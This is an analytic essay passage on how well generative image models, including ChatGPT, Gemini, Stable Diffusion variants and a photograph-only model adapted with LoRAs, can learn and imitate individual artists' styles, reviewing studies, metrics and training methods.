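Recent studies with artists have mostly tested commercial systems without fine-tuning them. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve contemporary artists for three works each and had ChatGPT produce two imitations of every work. The artists rated the imitations 3.58 out of 10 on average for how much they recognised their own style, and 4.83 for artistic value.

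Dinu and colleagues also compared the pictures using five networks. The average distance between original and imitation was 0.063 on a measure of colour and texture, but 0.463 on one sensitive to structure and fine detail. They conclude that ChatGPT reproduced the surface but not the composition, much as Mengert would expect.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The prompt asked for a "different composition and concept", so the difference in composition was partly requested. Distances from different networks also have no common scale, and almost any two pictures may be as close as 0.063 on that measure. ChatGPT worked from one picture at a time, including some photographs of sculptures and installations, whereas a fine-tuned model learns from a whole set.

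A follow-up, *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), repeated the questions with Google's Gemini. The average grade for recognisable style rose by 1.41 points to 4.99. Most of the artists still didn't accept the results as artworks, and they complained about poor colour mixing, a lack of depth and a failure to grasp the concept.

Some of those complaints are about the surface of the imitations as well as their deeper qualities. For example, Tom Chamberlain, an artist in the ChatGPT study who builds up drawings by repeatedly erasing and redrawing marks, said the imitations made him want "more hand, more touch".

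Several popular models also had significant difficulty reproducing well-known historical styles faithfully in *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025), which tested them with 73 prompts covering five centuries of painting. These results come from prompting, not fine-tuning. Frochte's LoRAs are closer to what a user would get by training a recent open model, but no panel of artists or lay viewers rated them.

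### Who has to be convinced

Porquet and colleagues argue that a copy can replace an illustrator's work even if the illustrator considers it a failure. The illustrator compares the copy with everything they meant to express, while a client may only need a picture that looks right on a book cover. Hönig and colleagues defend using lay raters on similar grounds, arguing that an imitation can hurt the artist's business if potential buyers accept it, whatever other artists think.

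By that standard, 18 pictures and 40 minutes of training are often enough, at least for buyers who mainly want the look. The ratings didn't measure how expressive the characters were, which matters to anyone who hires Mengert for that. The raters, who were on Mechanical Turk, also had no brief to fill and no money at stake. A test in which art directors chose between unlabelled pictures for a real commission would give a better idea of how much work an artist stands to lose.

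## Restoring a style to a model trained without paintings

Experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1 can't show what happens when a developer leaves a style out entirely. Hönig and colleagues used pictures that Stas Voloshin published too late to be in the model's training data, but the model was still trained on a great many paintings by other people. Version 2.0 was probably trained on some of Rutkowski's own pictures too, since Mostaque denied filtering out artists. Ren and colleagues estimate that 32.9% of the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4, or more than 191 million, contain artwork. A model trained on that much art may only have to recombine what it has already learned about paint.

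*Opt-In Art* is a stronger test because Ren and colleagues pretrained a model on photographs alone, then tried to teach it one painter's style at a time.

### A base model made from photographs

Ren and colleagues started from SA-1B, a collection of photographs, with captions written by a vision-language model. One filter removed the 4.7% of images whose captions contained art-related keywords. Another used CLIP to measure how closely each image matched a list of art terms, and removed a further 16.7%. They set the cut-offs by looking at borderline images. The filters left 9.11 million photographs.

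The researchers then trained an autoencoder and a U-Net from scratch, following the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They didn't reuse an existing autoencoder because it would already have learned to compress brushstrokes. According to *Art-Free Generative Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the autoencoder's training data also included filtered pictures from COCO, a standard collection of photographs.

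The model uses BERT as its text encoder instead of CLIP, which would have brought in knowledge of what paintings look like. BERT was trained only on text, so it may have learned that Matisse was a painter, but it never learned to connect his name with a picture.

Pretraining took 11,432 A100-hours, or about $15,900 at the August 2026 price, compared with 150,000 A100-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The resulting model is weaker in general. FID measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones as a group, so lower is better. On COCO captions, the model's FID was 23.60, while Stable Diffusion 1.4's was 12.54.

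### Teaching it a painter

Ren and colleagues chose 17 artists from WikiArt, including Matisse, Picasso, Derain, Corot and Lichtenstein. For each one they picked 9 to 50 paintings by hand and captioned what the paintings show. They then trained a LoRA on the U-Net with two losses added together:

L = L_style + 50 · L_content

The style loss is the usual training loss on the paintings. Each caption describes the scene, for example "people walking along a riverside path with colorful trees", and ends with "in the style of V∗ art", where V∗ is the trigger word. The content loss keeps the model's output unchanged when the prompt lacks that phrase. Together, the two losses train the LoRA to apply the painter's style only when the prompt includes the phrase. *Art-Free Generative Models* reports that the CSD score was only 0.14 without the content loss, so this loss matters for style as well.

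Each LoRA trained for 1,000 steps with five pictures per step. In an average set of about 22 paintings, each painting therefore appeared roughly 230 times, fewer than in the 18-picture runs on version 2.1. At the speed assumed earlier for Stable Diffusion on a rented A5000, an ordinary LoRA run of this length would cost about 34 cents. The content loss needs extra passes through the denoiser, which might raise the cost to 80 cents. So the lack of art in pretraining didn't push the cost outside the usual range.

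The user can also choose at which step of image generation to switch the style on. Switching it on early gives a heavily stylised picture, while switching it on late keeps more natural detail.

### What the adapted model achieved

With the LoRA, the photograph-only model's pictures had an average CSD score of 0.34. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.22 when Ren and colleagues prompted it with the artist's name. The adapted model did slightly worse on content, scoring 0.21 against 0.26. Viewers on Mechanical Turk saw three of the artist's paintings and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. In 76.2% of comparisons, they preferred the adapted model's picture to the one Stable Diffusion 1.4 made when prompted with the artist's name.

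These figures somewhat overstate how well the LoRA did, because the program scored each picture against the same hand-picked paintings the LoRA had trained on. Stable Diffusion had only the artist's name, and a name such as Picasso covers several very different periods.

A score of 0.34 may also look like a failure, because Somepalli and colleagues suggested that anything below 0.5 means the style is absent. But they compared each picture with the average vector of an artist's work, whereas Ren and colleagues averaged the scores for separate paintings, which gives lower numbers. If f is the generated picture's vector, scaled to length 1, and m is the average of the paintings' vectors, scaled in the same way before averaging, then

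average CSD = f · m = ‖m‖ · cos(f, m)

The length of m is less than 1 unless all the paintings have identical vectors. Suppose an artist's set has 22 paintings and a pair of them typically scores 0.4. Then ‖m‖ is about 0.65, and an average score of 0.34 corresponds to 0.52 on Somepalli and colleagues' measure. The 0.4 is assumed, but the example shows that their cut-off doesn't apply directly here.

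The fairest comparison uses the same kind of LoRA on both base models. Ren and colleagues did this for a related task, repainting an existing picture in the artist's style. The table shows how often viewers preferred the photograph-only model with its LoRA.

| Alternative | Preferred the photograph-only model with LoRA |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the artist's name | 65.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA | 52.6% |
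| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA and the name | 52.6% |
| StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34.8% |
| StyleAligned on the photograph-only model | 67.0% |

The 52.6% result is effectively a tie, because it falls within the margin of error. The study collected 2,242 responses from 42 people, so if each comparison got around 200, that margin is about seven percentage points either way. These viewers could see no advantage in the LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though that model was pretrained on millions of artworks. However, repainting a picture is easier than generating one from a prompt, because the original supplies the subject and layout.

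### StyleAligned

StyleAligned, which needs no training, was the only method that clearly beat the adapted model. When the models generated new pictures from prompts, viewers chose the photograph-only model with its LoRA over StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 only 31.5% of the time. StyleAligned's CSD score in that test was 0.47.

Hertz, Voynov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention*. The user supplies one reference picture, and the program copies its style while generating a new image.

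1. The program runs the drawing process backwards on the reference picture to find noise from which the model would draw it again.
2. It then draws the reference and the new picture side by side, each from its own noise and prompt.
3. In the self-attention layers, the new picture also takes in information from the reference.

With r for the reference and n for the new picture, the third step is

Attention(Q̂_n, [K_r ; K̂_n], [V_r ; V_n])

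The semicolon means that the program stacks the two sets of keys, and likewise the two sets of values. The hats mark an adjustment that gives the new picture's queries and keys the same average and spread as the reference's:

x̂ = σ_r · (x − μ_n) / σ_n + μ_r

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the picture. Without this adjustment, the styles matched less well, probably because too little information flowed from the reference. Hertz and colleagues also tried letting every picture in a set share attention with every other, but colours then leaked between pictures. For example, a green dinosaur in one picture caused green patches on the unicorns in others.

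StyleAligned, applied to SDXL, generated a set of four pictures in 29 seconds on an A100. In a survey, people preferred its sets to those from a LoRA trained on a single picture in 61.3% of 800 answers. But SDXL had also generated the reference pictures, so the test covered only styles the model could already produce.

Ren and colleagues then ran StyleAligned on the photograph-only model, and its CSD score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. StyleAligned doesn't change the denoiser, so it can transfer only what the denoiser already computes from the reference picture. A denoiser trained on photographs probably represents a Derain landscape as trees, water and odd lighting, with little about how Derain applied the paint. *Art-Free Generative Models* reports a similar drop for StyleID, another method that requires no training.

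### A missing name and missing pictures

Textual inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged too, and *Art-Free Generative Models* found that it worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the photograph-only model. The comparisons on ordinary models couldn't test this directly. The table combines this result with the others, with CSD scores for new pictures and votes for repainted ones.

| Method | What it trains | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Photograph-only model |
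|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAligned | Nothing | CSD score 0.47 | CSD score 0.22 |
| Textual inversion | One word's vector | Worked | Failed |
| LoRA | Weights added to the denoiser | 47.4% of votes | 52.6% of votes |

These results support the earlier distinction between a missing name, which a new word can restore, and missing pictures, which call for training weights.

The photograph-only model's different text encoder may also explain textual inversion's failure, since Baker found that replacing CLIP with another encoder halved the style similarity of learned words. The encoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because textual inversion worked in Gal and colleagues' original model, which had a BERT-type encoder. However, that encoder was trained together with its denoiser, unlike the photograph-only model's BERT. StyleAligned's failure is better evidence, because StyleAligned copies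 the style through self-attention rather than through the prompt.

An intermediate case is a model trained on plenty of art but none by a particular artist. In *Differentially Private Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Noisy Aggregated Embeddings*, Peetathawatchai, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two styles it probably couldn't already reproduce. The first set was 158 works by an artist called @eveismyname, who had agreed to the use. A few of them may have been in the model's training data, but the artist isn't widely known. The second was 47 pictograms for the Paris 2024 Olympics, which the organisers published months after the model came out.

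The researchers wanted to protect the individual pictures in small private collections, but they also tested ordinary textual inversion. They asked 25 people which better captured the style, a picture made with the learned word or one made without it.

| Style | With the learned word | Without it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| @eveismyname | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Paris 2024 pictograms | 16 | 6 | 3 |

So a new word helped even when the model had never seen the pictures, presumably because it knew similar illustrations and icons. This was an easy test, since any visible resemblance would beat a picture made with no adaptation. The study also included style guidance, which needs no training. It lost to a version of textual inversion that learns a word from each picture and averages the words, by 16 votes to 8 on @eveismyname and by 20 to 2 on the pictograms.

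An automatic measure, KID, matched the viewers' judgments on only one of the two styles. KID compares a group of generated pictures with a group of real ones, and a lower score means they are more alike. For @eveismyname, the score was 0.031 with the learned word and about 0.065 with a word that carried no information. For the pictograms, it was 0.138 with the learned word and about 0.127 with the uninformative one, so by this measure the learned word made the results slightly worse. Peetathawatchai and colleagues suspect that the network KID uses can't handle such abstract images.

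### How much art was left in the data

Ren and colleagues inspected 10,000 of the pictures that passed their filters and found that 71 (0.71%) still contained some form of art, down from 315 in a sample taken before filtering. Most of the 71 showed sculptures (38), logos (12) or installation art (12). The other nine showed drawings (3), advertisements (2), mosaics (2), a tapestry and a piece of digital art. At the same rate, the full collection would contain about 65,000 such pictures.

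The collection could have contained some paintings even though the sample had none. If a share p of the pictures showed paintings, the chance of missing them all in 10,000 random draws would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is 0.03%. At 95% confidence, the 9.11 million pictures could therefore have included up to roughly 2,700 paintings, assuming that the sample was random and the inspectors recognised every painting.

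The model is very unlikely to have learned these artists' styles from even 2,700 paintings. If all of them were by the 17 painters in the study, they would average about 159 per painter, below the imitation thresholds of roughly 200 to 400 that Verma and colleagues found for other models. The model might still have learned something about paint in general from a few thousand paintings. It could also have learned flat colour and hard outlines from logos and advertisements, which would help with an artist like Lichtenstein.

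Photographs carry some style through their framing, light and colour, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They used an attribution method to estimate which training pictures had most influenced a generated one. For a picture in Picasso's style, the five most influential all came from the small set of Picasso paintings. For one in Matisse's style and one in Lichtenstein's, the most influential were photographs. So few examples show little more than that the model can combine what it learned from photographs with a painter's style, though they do suggest that the LoRA wasn't simply pasting in pieces of its training paintings.

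### Which artists the result covers

The artists' fame should have made little difference here because the base model had seen almost no paintings, whereas in most fine-tuning experiments it has already learned a famous artist's style. The choice of artists still matters because of what they painted. Many of the WikiArt painters showed landscapes, streets, people and tables of food, and the prompts asked for similar subjects, such as kayakers on green water or a baker in a village. The model had already learned these subjects from photographs and needed only a new way to render them.

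A fantasy illustrator would be a harder test. A photograph-only model's training data includes lizards and faces, but hardly any dragons and few cartoon faces. The LoRA would have to supply the artist's invented creatures and simplified anatomy as well as the brushwork. That might take more pictures, or the LoRA might learn a few stock figures and repeat them. The results for the 17 historical styles don't settle the question. Ren and colleagues also trained a LoRA on 11 works by the living painter Alan Kenny, who judged the results mixed.

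The experiment also sets a modest standard by comparing its results with how Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from August 2022, responds to an artist's name. It doesn't show whether a photograph-only model ten times as large, with a modern transformer, would learn a style as easily. The larger model's broader visual knowledge might help, or its longer training on photographs might make it harder to move away from realism. Black Forest Labs saw something like this second effect when its FLUX.2 example became too realistic with longer training.

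### Styles that resist training

Some styles are hard to restore even to a model trained on plenty of art. Hönig and colleagues' artist A1 was one example, and Egger and Furer (2026) describe another in more detail in *AI-Experiment*. Hans Furer has painted roughly one picture a month for 50 years, and the computer scientist Bernhard Egger used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 separately on each decade of his work. Each decade had between 131 and 201 paintings, far more than most style runs use.

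Version 2.1 matched the style of Furer's 1980s work, when he painted many faces and bodies, better than version 1.5 and gave more detail. It struggled with the more abstract work of the 1990s, adding busy texture to backgrounds that Furer would have kept calm. Version 1.5 did this much less. The two men judged the pictures by eye and suggested that the difference in training data might be responsible.

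Their training recipe may also have contributed. They trained for up to 10,000 steps without captions, so the model had no words to separate subject from style, and it lost the ability to follow prompts. They considered this an advantage because they didn't want prompts to influence the art. Furer came to like the crowded backgrounds and began painting wilder ones himself.

Plain areas are a known weakness of fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning usually misses a style's colours and backgrounds, and that the model can't produce a black picture even after training only on a solid black image. This happens because α_t never quite reaches zero in the training formula z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, so even the noisiest latent contains a trace of the picture. The denoiser can learn to rely on that trace for overall colour and brightness,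 but it starts a new picture from pure noise, which doesn't contain the trace.

This particularly affects artists who use very dark, very light or uniform backgrounds. It doesn't explain why version 1.5 handled Furer's abstract decade better than 2.1, because both start from pure noise. One remedy is to train with noise adapted to the style, which Everaert and colleagues found in earlier work improves the match.

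Newer models have a related problem. Choi, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Style-Friendly SNR Sampler for Style-Driven Generation*, report that recent models struggle to learn new styles, and they blame the way training programs choose the amount of noise. The signal-to-noise ratio at step t is

SNR(t) = α_t² / σ_t²

When the signal-to-noise ratio is high, the picture is nearly clean and the denoiser learns to sharpen details. When the ratio is low, the picture is mostly noise and the denoiser learns broad features of style, such as colour schemes and lighting. Pretraining settings favour high ratios, so fine-tuning with the same settings mostly trains the model on details of objects. Choi and colleagues found that this often fails to reproduce a personal style.

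Their remedy is to train more often on heavily noised images, concentrating on the noise levels that correspond to about the first 10% of the generation steps, or roughly the first three of the 28 steps they used. They tested the method on FLUX-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SANA. It leaves the loss and the network unchanged, so a user only has to change how the training script samples the timestep t.
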